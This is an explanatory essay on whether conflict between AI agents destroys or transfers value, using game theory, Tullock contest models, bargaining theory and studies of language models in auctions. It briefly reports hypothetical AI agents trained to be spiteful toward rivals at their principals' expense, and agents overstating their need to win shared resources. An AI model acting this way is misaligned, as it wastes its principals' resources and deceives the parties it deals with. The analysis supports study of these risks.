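# Does Conflict Between AI Agents Destroy Value or Mainly Transfer It?

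## What does it mean for a conflict to destroy value or transfer it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, such as buying goods, negotiating a contract or defending a computer network. It usually acts for a person or an organisation, called its principal. Two agents with different principals or goals will sometimes want things they cannot both have, and each may try to outbid, outmanoeuvre or sabotage the other. Such a conflict can move things from one holder to another, which is a transfer. It can also cause a loss, meaning a fall in the total value, when the rivals use up resources in the struggle, damage what they are fighting over or miss gains they would otherwise have made. Most conflicts involve both. For example, a thief who breaks a $200 window to steal a $50 radio causes a transfer of $50 and a loss of $200.

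### Games, payoffs and sums

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides the vocabulary for distinguishing destroyed value from transferred value. A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a consequence for every combination of strategies. The consequence may be a sum of money, but game theory uses only the players' evaluations of it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains. A player's payoff is the number that expresses this evaluation. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain in payoff always equals the other's loss. Two players in such a game have exactly opposed preferences, and *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* concludes that "there is nothing for them to cooperate about".

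People use "zero-sum" more loosely in everyday speech, for any dealing in which something passes from one holder to another, such as a theft, a bet or an election. Abram Demski, in *"Zero Sum" Is a Misnomer* (2020), objects that a transfer can be zero-sum in resources but far from zero-sum in payoffs. The simplest reason is diminishing returns, the tendency of each further dollar to matter less to someone who already has many. *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto*, an essay on cooperation, describes an island whose five inhabitants hold $800, $145, $30, $10 and $5. It measures each islander's wellbeing by the logarithm of their money, so that doubling a holding adds the same amount whatever its size. If $40 moves from the richest islander to the other four, $10 each, the total amount of money stays the same. But on a base-10 scale the richest loses about 0.02 points, while the others gain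 about 0.93 between them, most of it going to the two poorest. A theft that moved money the other way would also be zero-sum in dollars, but it would lower the island's total wellbeing.

That total, however, assumes that a point of one person's wellbeing can be compared with a point of another's. Game theory doesn't justify this comparison, because the zero and the unit of each player's payoff scale are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer. Demski illustrates this with matching pennies, a children's game in which Alice and Bob call heads or tails at the same moment. Alice wins if the calls match, and Bob wins if they differ. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, the payoffs always add up to 1. Subtracting 1 from all of Alice's payoffs makes them add up to 0. The game now seems unfair to Alice, who can only lose or break even, but neither player has any reason to play differently. Multiplying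 Alice's original payoffs by 100 means the sum is no longer even constant, yet neither change alters the players' preferences, and so the game remains the same.

Demski therefore proposes a test that works on any scale. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Demski calls a game "completely adversarial" if no possible outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other.

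By the same reasoning, "negative-sum" has no clear meaning as a description of a game. It can describe an interaction that leaves the parties with less in total than they had before, as long as one says what is being added up and what the result is compared with. One commenter on Demski's essay suggested the form "zero sum in X". Theft is zero-sum in property if the thief breaks nothing, whatever it does to happiness. Another commenter gave the example of two people who arm-wrestle for a candy bar. The match is zero-sum if they had to divide the bar between them anyway, positive-sum if they would otherwise have had no candy, and negative-sum if each would otherwise have had a bar.

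### An account with four entries

To judge whether a conflict destroyed value or transferred it, one needs a unit, a starting point and a list of what to count. The list consists mostly of what changed hands, what the rivals spent on fighting, what the fighting damaged (including gains it prevented), and what third parties gained or lost.

Suppose two agents, A and B, hold 30 credits each, and B also controls an account with another 100 credits that A claims. The total is 160. Assume for now that a credit is worth the same to both agents, with no diminishing returns. If A takes the 100 credits at no other cost to anyone, the result is a pure transfer, because A ends with 130, B ends with 30, and the total is still 160.

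Now suppose each agent spends 20 credits on the struggle, perhaps on computing power or legal fees. How much rivals spend depends on the rules of the contest, but neither the winner nor the loser gets it back, so the total here falls to 120. If the struggle also destroys 30 of the disputed credits before A gets them, 90 remain. If the two agents also jam a service that other people rely on, costing those people 25 credits, the total for everyone is 65.

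| What happens | A holds | B holds | Change for outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conflict | 30 | 130 | 0 | 160 |
| A seizes the prize at no cost | 130 | 30 | 0 | 160 |
| Each side also spends 20 | 110 | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| The prize also loses 30 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Outsiders also lose 25 | 80 | 10 | −25 | 65 |

In the last row, A still ends 50 credits richer than it started, while B ends 120 poorer and the outsiders 25 poorer, for a net loss of 95. The fight would look like a success if we counted only A, and the loss would appear to be only 70 if we counted A and B but left out the outsiders.

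A transfer can also raise the total. Suppose the prize is a data set that earns 100 credits for B but would earn 150 for A. If A seizes it at no cost, the total rises from 160 to 210. If A wins it in a fight where each side spends 20, the total is 170, which is still 10 more than before, but B has lost 120. *Positive Sum Doesn't Mean "Win-Win"* (2026) makes the general point: if one person gains $5 and another loses $2, the sum is positive but somebody is still worse off. Economists call such a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so.

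A could have compensated B by buying the data set for 120 credits, payable out of A's earnings. That would have left A with 60 and B with 150, for a total of 210, and both would have been better off than at the start. The fight therefore left the total 10 higher than doing nothing would have, but 40 lower than the sale would have. The sale depends on conditions that *Positive Sum Doesn't Mean "Win-Win"* sets out: the winner's gain must take a form that it can hand over in whatever portions the deal requires, everyone must know how much each side gains or loses, and the winner must be able to commit in advance to paying.

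### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

Whether a conflict destroys value or only transfers it also determines whether the rivals have anything to negotiate about. In a strictly zero-sum game they have nothing, since any outcome that is better for one side is worse for the other. When fighting is costly, both sides can gain by settling. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight for the whole sum, at a cost of $20 each and with even chances of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each of them, so both do better with any split from 31/69 to 69/31. The set of settlements that every party prefers to fighting is called the bargaining range. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let the first side win with probability *p*, and let fighting cost the two sides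 *c*₁ and *c*₂. If neither side minds or enjoys risk, the first side's share can lie anywhere between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. Unless the limits of the prize cut this range short, its width is *c*₁ + *c*₂, which is the total value the fight would destroy.

The same is true of the 100 disputed credits. With even chances and 20 credits of spending on each side, the range is 40 credits wide. If fighting would also destroy 30 credits of the prize, the winner gets only 70, each agent expects 0.5 × 70 − 20 = 15 from a fight, and the range grows to 70 credits. The 25 credits that outsiders would lose do not widen the range, because that loss gives the agents no extra reason to settle unless they care about outsiders.

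Fearon argues that even when both sides expect to gain from a fight, it is inefficient *ex post*, after the event, because both would have done better to reach the same result without the costs of fighting. Fearon adds that risk-averse sides would prefer some settlement even to a fight that cost nothing. Diminishing returns make an agent risk-averse in this way. A free coin toss for the 100 credits is zero-sum in credits and leaves each agent with either 130 or 30. If an agent's payoff is the logarithm of what it holds, the toss is worth the same to it as a certain holding of about 62. Either agent would therefore give up some of its expected winnings to avoid the toss, and would prefer even a guaranteed 33 credits from the prize.

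These results assume that rivals can divide the prize and that they will keep their promises. As an example of a prize that cannot be divided, Fearon mentions the Spanish throne, the subject of the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War. But rivals can often add a cash payment, take turns or draw lots, so Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars by itself. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the real obstacle is keeping promises, even where the prize is indivisible. Because fighting is costly, there is still an agreement that both sides prefer to war, but they may not abide by it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, in *When Would AGIs Engage in Conflict?*, give the case of two countries that agree to assign a holy site by lottery. Once the draw is over, the loser has no reason to give way rather than fight, unless something binds it to honour the result.

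*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats pure conflict, in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed, as a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination but otherwise not even in war. Winning therefore means gaining by one's own values, which is different from beating the opponent. A successful strike, for example, does not ruin the employer, and it may be one that never takes place. In the preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalls that this idea was new even to John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become Britain's defence minister. Strachey told him he had always known that conflict could exist alongside common interest, but had thought the two were separable until the book showed him how a single conflict could contain both.

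### Whose value counts

Most dealings between AI agents will probably be of this mixed kind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) expects agents that serve their users faithfully to have partly shared and partly opposed aims, as their users do. It defines conflict broadly, as any outcome in such a setting where a Pareto improvement was possible, which includes lawsuits, wars and the overfishing of a lake. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni similarly call a conflict costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other possible outcome. This test is sound but limited, because a quarrel counts as costly whether it wastes one credit or 95. They concede in a footnote that the test does not single out the particularly bad conflicts. Doing that requires measuring how much value was lost, and the result depends on who measures it.

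Suppose that each principal has trained its agent to finish ahead of the other, so that an agent's payoff is its own credits minus its rival's. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so the conflict is zero-sum for the agents. If each agent burns 20 credits, neither payoff changes, and neither agent has any reason to hold back. But the principals own the credits and are 40 poorer in total, so the conflict is negative-sum for them.

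Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni draw this distinction for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which people usually mean AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A conflict may destroy value by human standards but not by the standards of the AGIs that wage it. They say this could happen if an agent is purely spiteful and acts as though its aim were to minimise the other's payoff, or if it is unforgiving and would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything short of its preferred settlement. They think these pure forms are unlikely and worry more about milder versions, because an agent that takes some satisfaction in its rival's losses will count part of the damage as a benefit and so prefer fewer settlements to fighting. Training could produce such agents if developers select whichever agents score best relative to their opponents, since an agent may then do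 well by giving up some of its own score to lower everyone else's.

An agent can count gains and losses differently from its principal even if it isn't spiteful. Fearon notes that leaders sometimes go to war because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He sets that case aside to study states that act as a single decision-maker, but an agent that fights with its principal's money and gets credit only for winning is in much the same position as those leaders.

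The principals' accounts do not cover everybody either. When two selling agents start a price war, both principals lose profit, so the price war is negative-sum for them. But much of that profit goes to their customers, so the price war may be mostly a transfer when everyone is counted. Counting everyone also brings back the assumption that Demski warned about, because it means adding up gains and losses across people to whom a credit does not matter equally. If the outsiders in the worked example hold very little, their loss of 25 credits may matter more than A's gain of 50, and we cannot tell from the credits alone whether it does.

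## How much of a prize is used up in the fight for it?

Theft wastes resources even when the thief breaks nothing, as the American economist Gordon Tullock explained in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967). The transfer itself may destroy nothing, but the prospect of it leads thieves to spend time and money on burglary, and owners to spend money on locks, alarms and police. That time and money could have gone into producing something instead. Even owners who are never robbed lose what they spend on protection.

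Tullock was mainly interested in monopolies and tariffs. Economists at the time treated the extra profit that a tariff gives a protected firm as a transfer from its customers, so they left it out of the cost to society. Tullock pointed out that firms will spend money to get such a tariff, much as thieves spend effort on burglary. Economists now call this rent seeking. Dissipation is the share of the prize that the contestants together use up. A conflict is mostly a transfer when dissipation is low, but when it is close to 100%, the contestants together spend about as much as the prize is worth.

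### A lottery in which effort buys the tickets

In 1980 Tullock proposed a simple model for calculating how much of a prize is used up in the fight for it. He meant it to fit a court trial or "any other two-party conflict" (quoted in Sorokin and Matros, 2026, *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*). The contest works like a lottery in which each unit of effort is one ticket, so a side's chance of winning is its effort divided by the total effort.

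Suppose rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Rival *i* spends effort *xᵢ*, measured in the same units as the prize, and total effort is *X*. The rival wins with probability *xᵢ*/*X*, so its expected payoff is *V* × *xᵢ*/*X* − *xᵢ*. One more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by (*X* − *xᵢ*)/*X*², which shrinks as its effort grows. It therefore adds effort until the expected gain from another unit, *V*(*X* − *xᵢ*)/*X*², falls to 1, the amount that unit uses up. If *n* equal rivals each spend *x*, then *X* = *nx*, and the condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1. Each rival spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

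When two rivals fight over a prize of 100 credits, each spends 25, for a total of 50. Each wins half the time, so each expects to come out 25 ahead. The bargaining range, meaning the splits that would leave neither rival worse off than fighting, therefore runs from 25/75 to 75/25. Their chances of winning would be the same if each spent a single credit, but then either could gain by spending more. With five rivals, each spends 16 and expects to gain only 4, and total spending rises to 80.

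### Why cheaper effort does not make the contest cheaper

Suppose a unit of effort costs *c* instead of 1. Each rival adds effort until the gain from another unit has fallen to *c*, which gives *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*c*). It therefore spends *cx* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², which doesn't depend on *c*. If AI makes effort ten times cheaper for everyone, two rivals for 100 credits will each make 250 units of effort instead of 25, and each will still spend 25 credits. The odds depend only on the ratio of efforts, so making effort cheaper for both sides gives neither a reason to spend less.

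The result covers only what the rivals spend, and outsiders may fare worse. Suppose two firms compete for a contract by sending messages to officials. If the price of a message falls to a tenth, the firms spend the same total but send ten times as many messages, which the officials have to read.

A similar result holds in some different settings. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) studies people who pay to prove their ability, for example by passing a demanding exam that teaches them nothing. The share of the benefit that they waste does not depend on the exam's difficulty or the size of the reward, provided that difficulty raises everyone's costs in the same proportion. Doubling the reward doubles both the benefit and what people spend to get it. In the standard textbook version of the model, people waste exactly half the benefit. The paper also considers tournaments,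 where waste rises with the number of candidates and falls with the number of prizes. In one simple case with a single prize and *N* candidates, the wasted share is (*N* − 1)/*N*, the same as in Tullock's contest.

### What makes rivals spend less

Rivals spend less if each further unit of effort costs more than the last. A law firm, for example, might have to pay overtime and then hire less suitable people. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the last unit costs twice as much as the average one. Rivals stop when the last unit is no longer worth its cost, so they spend half as much as they would if every unit cost the same. For two equal rivals and a prize of 100, total spending falls from 50 to 25. Spending still depends on how steeply costs rise, not on their overall level.

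Rivals also spend less when chance plays a larger part in who wins, because extra effort then improves their odds less. This can happen when a judge or customer is hard to sway. A more general version of Tullock's formula raises each side's effort to a power *r* before comparing them, and a lower *r* means that chance matters more. A side that makes three times as much effort as its rival wins about 63% of the time if *r* is 0.5, 75% if *r* is 1 and 90% if *r* is 2. Two equal rivals together spend *r*/2 of the prize, as long as *r* is no higher than 2, so for a prize of 100 credits they spend 25 at *r* = 0.5 and all 100 at *r* = 2.

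Sorokin and Matros show that this pattern depends on how one side's effort affects the other's. In Tullock's formula, extra effort by the leader always makes the trailing side's next unit of effort less effective. This suits a patent race in which strong patents shut the second firm out. But if discoveries spread through imitation and staff changing jobs, the leader's research can make the other firm's research more effective. In Sorokin and Matros's model, which allows for both cases, effort, and therefore waste, is highest when the leader's effort hampers the trailing side moderately, and lower when the effect is stronger or weaker.

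Inequality between the rivals also greatly reduces their total spending, because the weaker side has little to gain from competing harder and the stronger side doesn't need to. Suppose effort costs A 1 credit per unit and costs B 4. Each side adds effort until another unit would no longer be worth its cost, which leads A to make four times as much effort as B and win 80% of the time. A makes 16 units of effort and B makes 4, so each spends 16 credits. The total is 32, compared with 50 for equal rivals. After costs, A expects to gain 64 credits and B only 4.

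The result about lower effort costs depends on whether both rivals have the AI agent. If only one of two equal rivals adopts an agent that cuts the cost of effort to a tenth, total spending falls from 50 to about 17. Once the other adopts the same agent, spending returns to 50. Researchers who study early adopters could therefore conclude that AI makes contests less wasteful, even if the saving disappears when everyone has it.

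### When the greatest effort always wins

As *r* grows without limit, chance disappears and the side that makes the most effort always wins. This is an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder gets the prize but every bidder pays. Equal rivals then spend the whole prize between them on average. They have to bid at random, because if A always bid 40, B would bid 41 and A would have done better to bid nothing. With two rivals and a prize of 100 credits, each must be equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100. A bid of 40 then wins 40% of the time, so it breaks even on average, as does every other bid in the range. Each side spends 50 on average and has an expected gain of zero.

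The table compares average total spending on a prize of 100 credits under the two sets of rules, with *r* equal to 1 in Tullock's contest.

| Rivals | Tullock's contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal rivals | 50 | 100 |
| Five equal rivals | 80 | 100 |
| Two equal rivals, effort ten times cheaper for both | 50 | 100 |
| Two equal rivals, cost rising with the square of effort | 25 | 100 |
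| Two rivals, one with a fourfold cost advantage | 32 | 25 |
| Two rivals, one with a tenfold cost advantage | 17 | 10 |

Rising marginal costs do not reduce waste in the all-pay auction, because the highest bid wins, however small its lead. But inequality between the rivals reduces waste much more than in Tullock's contest. If each unit of effort costs B four times as much as it costs A, B will never make more than 25 units, because 25 units cost it 100 credits, the full value of the prize. A can therefore be sure of winning with slightly more than 25, and B usually gives up without bidding. The less chance affects the outcome, the more the waste depends on the rivals being evenly matched.

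A contest can also use up the whole prize when luck plays a large part. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyses rivals who pay for one random draw after another, stop when they have a result they like, and win if theirs is the best. Examples are firms that build prototype after prototype and an AI agent that generates many answers and submits the best one. If the number of draws is unlimited, equal rivals together spend exactly the value of the prize on average. With two rivals, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per draw, each accepts only a result in the top 2%, and so needs 50 draws on average. If draws become ten times cheaper, each accepts only the top 0.2% and needs 500 draws on average, at the same total cost. If the rules instead limit each rival to ten draws at a cost of 1 each, the two can spend at most 20 between them.

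### Contests with many rounds

Lawsuits, wars and struggles over technical standards usually consist of many smaller fights. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) finds that even a long series of fights usually does not use up the whole prize, because an early lead discourages both sides.

Their formula for unequal rivals gives the spending in a best-of-three contest for 100 credits, in which each round is a Tullock contest. If each side wins one of the first two rounds, the last is an ordinary contest for the whole prize, so the rivals spend 50 in total and each expects to gain 25. In the second round, the leader stands to gain 75 by winning, because it would have 100 for certain instead of an expected 25. The trailing side stands to gain only 25, since a win would take it from nothing to an expected 25. The leader spends about 14 on that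 round and the trailing side about 5. The leader wins it three times out of four, so only one series in four reaches a third round. The two sides spend about 33 in total on the first round. Average spending per series is about 64, which is more than the 50 spent in a single-round contest but well below the prize of 100.

Deng and colleagues prove that total effort stays below the value of the prize if the contest can end after a finite number of rounds. In a tug-of-war, where one side needs a certain lead to win, a substantial part of the prize is not used up, no matter how large the required lead is. The trailing side eventually stops trying, even when the leader is still far from winning.

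Spending can come arbitrarily close to the full prize only if leads remain easy to reverse and the leader still has reason to compete. One example is a contest that requires many consecutive wins, because a single defeat wipes out all progress. Deng and colleagues also apply this to competition over new technologies, where a change in the environment can suddenly make an advantage worthless. Competition between AI developers, or between firms that use their agents, would fit this description if each new model cancelled the lead the last one gave.

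### Producing or fighting

So far, the rivals have fought over a prize that already existed. In many conflicts, however, they could have used the resources they fight with to produce more of what they want. Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas and other economists therefore studied agents who divide their resources between producing and fighting.

Suppose two agents have 100 hours of computing each. An hour of production makes one credit of output, and an hour of fighting raises the agent's share of the joint output, according to Tullock's formula. If each agent fights for *x* hours, their joint output is 200 − 2*x*. One more hour of fighting raises an agent's share by about 1/(4*x*), which is worth (200 − 2*x*)/(4*x*) credits, but the agent loses half a credit, its share of what it would have produced in that hour. The gain equals the loss when *x* is 50, so each agent spends half its time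 fighting, and together they produce 100 credits instead of 200. Someone who looked only for damage or theft would miss this loss, because the other 100 credits were never produced.

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) explains why such a conflict can favour the poorer side. If one agent has 140 hours and the other has 60, both still spend 50 hours fighting in this model, so they divide the output equally. The richer agent produces 90 credits and the poorer one 10, and each ends up with 50. The conflict halves total output but raises the poorer agent's share from 30% to 50%. Compared with what they could have produced in peace, the poorer agent loses 10 credits and the richer one loses 90.

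Skaperdas, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992), found that agents need not fight even when nobody enforces ownership. If fighting barely changes the odds of winning, both may do better by putting everything into production. Skaperdas also found that an agent whose resources are more productive tends to have less power, other things being equal, because it gives up more output for every hour it spends fighting.

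A settlement prevents only the losses that have not yet occurred. In their survey *Economics of Conflict* (2007), Garfinkel and Skaperdas emphasise that rivals arm even when they expect to settle, because their strength affects how much each can demand. In the example above, the agents might agree to divide their output without fighting, but each would still have spent 50 hours preparing to fight. An AI agent that spends its principal's computing budget on gathering threats and evidence before it negotiates could cause a large loss without starting a fight.

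de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, simulated a population of 10,000 simple agents in which some produce and others fight. Each agent interacts with four neighbours on a grid. Cooperators create wealth when they meet, defectors exploit cooperators, and fighters force their neighbours into contests with Tullock's odds. The winner takes what the loser staked, so a fight only redistributes wealth. But every agent also loses 10% of its resources each round, as though through wear and tear. If everyone cooperates, each agent's holdings level off at 36 units. Without any cooperators they shrink towards zero, even though no fight consumes anything, because nobody replaces what wears out.

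### Who receives the money

The stakes in that simulation go to the winner, whereas in Tullock's contest nobody gets the effort back. Whether a bid is a loss or a transfer depends on whether someone else receives it. When two firms each spend 50 credits of staff time on lobbying for a licence, society loses 100 credits' worth of work. If the government instead sells the licence through an all-pay auction and collects 50 credits from each firm, the firms lose the same amount, but the government gains it, so the bids are a transfer. A bribe is also a transfer, though people may then waste effort competing for the job of the official who collects it.

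Most payments by an AI agent will be part loss and part transfer. Suppose an agent pays 20 credits for computing power that costs the supplier 12 credits to provide. The 12 credits are a loss because they represent electricity and machine time that other users could have had. The other 8 are the supplier's profit, which is a transfer. If rival agents drive up the price of scarce chips, much of their extra spending may be a transfer to the chips' owners. In such cases, dissipation figures that count everything the rivals spend will overstate the loss to society.

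### How language models bid

There is little evidence on how much language models would spend in contests like these. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, and found no published comparison for Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. People in laboratory contests tend to spend more than the theory predicts. Teo suggests that language models will stay closer to the theory's predictions in well-known games, because their training data contain the textbook solutions. That would make them less wasteful than people in the same contest. If they followed the theory, two equal agents would still use up half the prize under Tullock's rules and all of it in an all-pay auction.

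Ordinary auctions give some reason to doubt that models follow the textbook so closely. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old. Usually three bidders competed over 15 rounds. In each round, every bidder received a random private value for the prize and could revise its plan after seeing the results. When the winner had to pay its own bid, the models, like people, bid more than the theory predicts for bidders who are indifferent to risk. Their bids came much closer to the predictions when the prompt explained how to check whether a different bid would have been more profitable. The amount that agents waste may therefore depend partly on how their principals instruct them.

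Shah and colleagues supplemented these experiments with simulated all-pay auctions, and they discuss a difficulty in judging how bidders play them. If values and bids must come from a fixed grid, such as whole dollars, and all bidders use the same rule to turn a value into a bid, someone can always gain by departing from that rule. This is true however fine the grid is.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including an all-pay auction. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials per combination. Nine stronger models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. The competitive games ran for fifteen rounds, and players could see all previous rounds. Affonso combined results from the all-pay auction, two other auctions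 and a game of dividing forces between battlefields into an index of competitiveness. All 25 models scored between 0.28 and 0.38, whereas their rates of cooperation in other games ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The index does not measure what share of a prize the models would use up, but the similar scores suggest that agents from different developers may be fairly evenly matched in contests, and evenly matched contestants use up more of the prize.

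*Model Performance Leaderboard*, a page by the company Atypica, lists average bids in single-round all-pay auctions of 29.6 for Claude Haiku, 26.2 for Gemini Flash and 34.4 for GPT Mini. How much of the prize these bids used up depends on its size and the number of bidders. For a prize of 100, theory predicts an average bid of 50 with two bidders and 33 with three, so the models could have bid cautiously against one opponent or used up nearly the whole prize against two.

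Language models may avoid one human reason for overspending. People often continue a failing project because they have already invested in it (the sunk cost effect). *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B was given descriptions of projects with poor prospects. Mentioning an earlier investment made almost no difference to whether the model chose to continue, while the effect in people is about 35 percentage points. However, the model was not competing with anyone, and ignoring sunk costs can also prolong a contest. An agent that ignores the 90 credits it has already spent should spend 15 more to win a prize of 100. It will then have paid 105 credits for the prize, and a rival that reasons the same way may continue too.

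### What cheap, fast and similar agents change

If many firms use agents built on the same few models, rivals will be more alike than teams of people with different talents, which increases the share of the prize used up in the fight. Unequal access to computing power has the opposite effect, because it gives one side a cost advantage even when both use the same model. If that advantage is large and lasting, more of the prize would survive, but nearly all of it would go to the stronger side.

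A firm that needs a hundred good negotiators will struggle to find the last few, but the hundredth copy of an AI agent costs about as much as the first, as long as there is spare computing power. This removes one of the main restraints on effort in Tullock's contest. However, the number of rivals rises only if more principals join the contest. Ten copies that work for one principal are a single contestant, since the principal gains nothing when one of them takes the prize from another.

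Speed can increase or reduce waste. Fast agents can fit many more rounds into a dispute, and waste will be high if each round can overturn the last. In financial markets, where being slightly faster can decide who makes a trade, spending on speed resembles an all-pay auction. But a fast agent might turn an early success into a decisive lead before its rival can respond, which would give the rival reason to quit sooner.

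Cheaper entry is probably the most important way AI could increase the waste, because the cost of entering a contest does not cancel out as the cost of each unit of effort does. Suppose preparing a bid for a prize of 100 credits costs 30, before any further effort. One firm will enter, but a second will stay out because its expected gain from competing is only 25, less than the cost of entry. The total cost is therefore about 30. If agents reduce the entry cost to 4, five firms can enter and just break even. Together they spend 80 on effort and 20 on entering, which uses up the entire prize. Cheaper legal work could have a similar effect on disputes that people now drop as too small to pursue.

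## Why would capable agents fight when a settlement would suit both better?

The rivals in any of these contests could share the prize according to their odds of winning and keep what they would have spent on fighting. In the 1995 article that describes the bargaining range, Fearon asks why states so often fail to do this. Fearon found that most explanations of war show only that a state can gain more from war than it loses, and do not explain why the two sides fail to reach an agreement that would be worth even more to both.

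Suppose A and B dispute a prize of 100 credits. A would win a fight 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10 credits. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 credits from a fight, and B can expect 30. Both would do better with any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70. If A's chance of winning rose to 80%, this range would move up to between 70 and 90. A would get a larger share of the settlement but would have no more reason to fight, because fighting would still cost the two sides 20 credits in total.

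The puzzle is why the agents fight when fighting destroys 20 credits, not who ends up with the prize. If B owned all 100 credits before A appeared, a peaceful settlement would still transfer at least 50 to A. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes the same point about people and far more capable AI systems. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which may be less than it had before the two met. If capable agents always settled, conflict between them would be almost entirely a transfer, apart from what they spent preparing to fight.

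### Rivals who can't see each other's strength

Now suppose A does not know how strong B is. Fighting still costs each side 10 credits. B would win 30% of the time if it is weak and 70% if it is strong, and A thinks the two are equally likely. A weak B can expect 20 credits from a fight, and a strong B 60. A makes a single offer, and B fights if the offer is less than it expects to get from fighting.

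| A offers B | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | B accepts, A keeps 80 | B fights, A expects 20 | 50 |
| 60 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | 40 |

A does better on average by offering 20, even though a strong B will refuse. So they fight half the time, although neither side has made a mistake. Each fight destroys 20 credits, which makes the average loss 10. A would make the safer offer only if it thought the probability that B was strong was above two-thirds.

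Raising the cost of fighting can prevent the loss altogether. If a fight cost each side 25 credits, a strong B would accept 45, so A could keep 55 for certain, which is more than the 50 the gamble would still be worth. In this example, the average loss grows with the cost of fighting until that cost reaches 20 credits each, then drops to zero. AI that makes fighting cheaper could therefore increase the total loss if it leads agents to gamble on fights they would otherwise have avoided.

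B can't convince A that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak B would say the same to be offered 60 credits instead of 20. Fearon proves that in a model like this one, announcements that B loses nothing by making affect neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided that A does not choose its demand at random. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that AI agents may likewise overstate their need or priority when they compete for a shared resource. In July 1914, Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings did little to change German minds.

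B can make its claim more believable by doing something a weak side would not dare to do, such as mobilising an army, but the most convincing signals tend to carry a real risk of war. Evidence can also lose its value once the other side has seen it. Before the war of 1904, Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances against Russia at about even, while Russia's leaders felt almost certain of victory. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. An AI agent that has found a flaw in its rival's software is in a similar position, because demonstrating the flaw would let the rival repair it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes an equivalent problem in the sale of information, where buyers want to inspect the information before they pay but already have it once they have inspected it.

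Sometimes rivals disagree about their odds of winning. If A puts its own chance at 60% and B puts its own at 70%, A will want at least 50 credits and B at least 60, which together exceed the prize. Fearon points out that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so disagreement must come from either private information or limits in an agent's reasoning. He suspects that limited reasoning may matter more, because he found no clear case of leaders becoming less confident of victory when their opponent stood firm.

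A side may even fight over something it would rather concede, so that others do not think it weak. This motive could be strong for an AI agent that runs as thousands of copies. If the copies behave alike, every future opponent can infer from one copy's concession what the others would concede.

Private information makes a fight possible but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example above, an observer who knows everything A knows can say only that the agents will fight half the time.

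### When no bargaining procedure can save every deal

In that example, A could have prevented the fight by offering 60 credits, which would have left it no worse off than fighting B without negotiating, but it gambled for more. In other situations, even a well-designed procedure cannot guarantee that the parties make every worthwhile deal.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a seller who owns one indivisible object and a buyer who wants it. Their theorem has several conditions:

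- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself, but not to the other.
- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range.
- The ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a trade would be worthwhile.
- Both sides are indifferent to risk and free to walk away.
- Nobody else subsidises the deal.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that the object changes hands if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does.

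It is hard to give both sides a reason to be honest at the same time. Suppose a mediator asks a buyer and a seller how much they value an item and arranges a trade if the buyer's value is higher. If the buyer pays the seller's reported value, it has no reason to understate its own, because its report affects only whether the trade happens. Likewise, the seller has no reason to exaggerate if it receives the buyer's reported value. But if the seller reports $30 and the buyer $70, the buyer pays $30, the seller receives $70, and the mediator has to provide the other $40. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other scheme removes the need for a subsidy. Their result covers every form of haggling, because a mediator who knew how each side would haggle at each value could produce the same outcome from honest reports.

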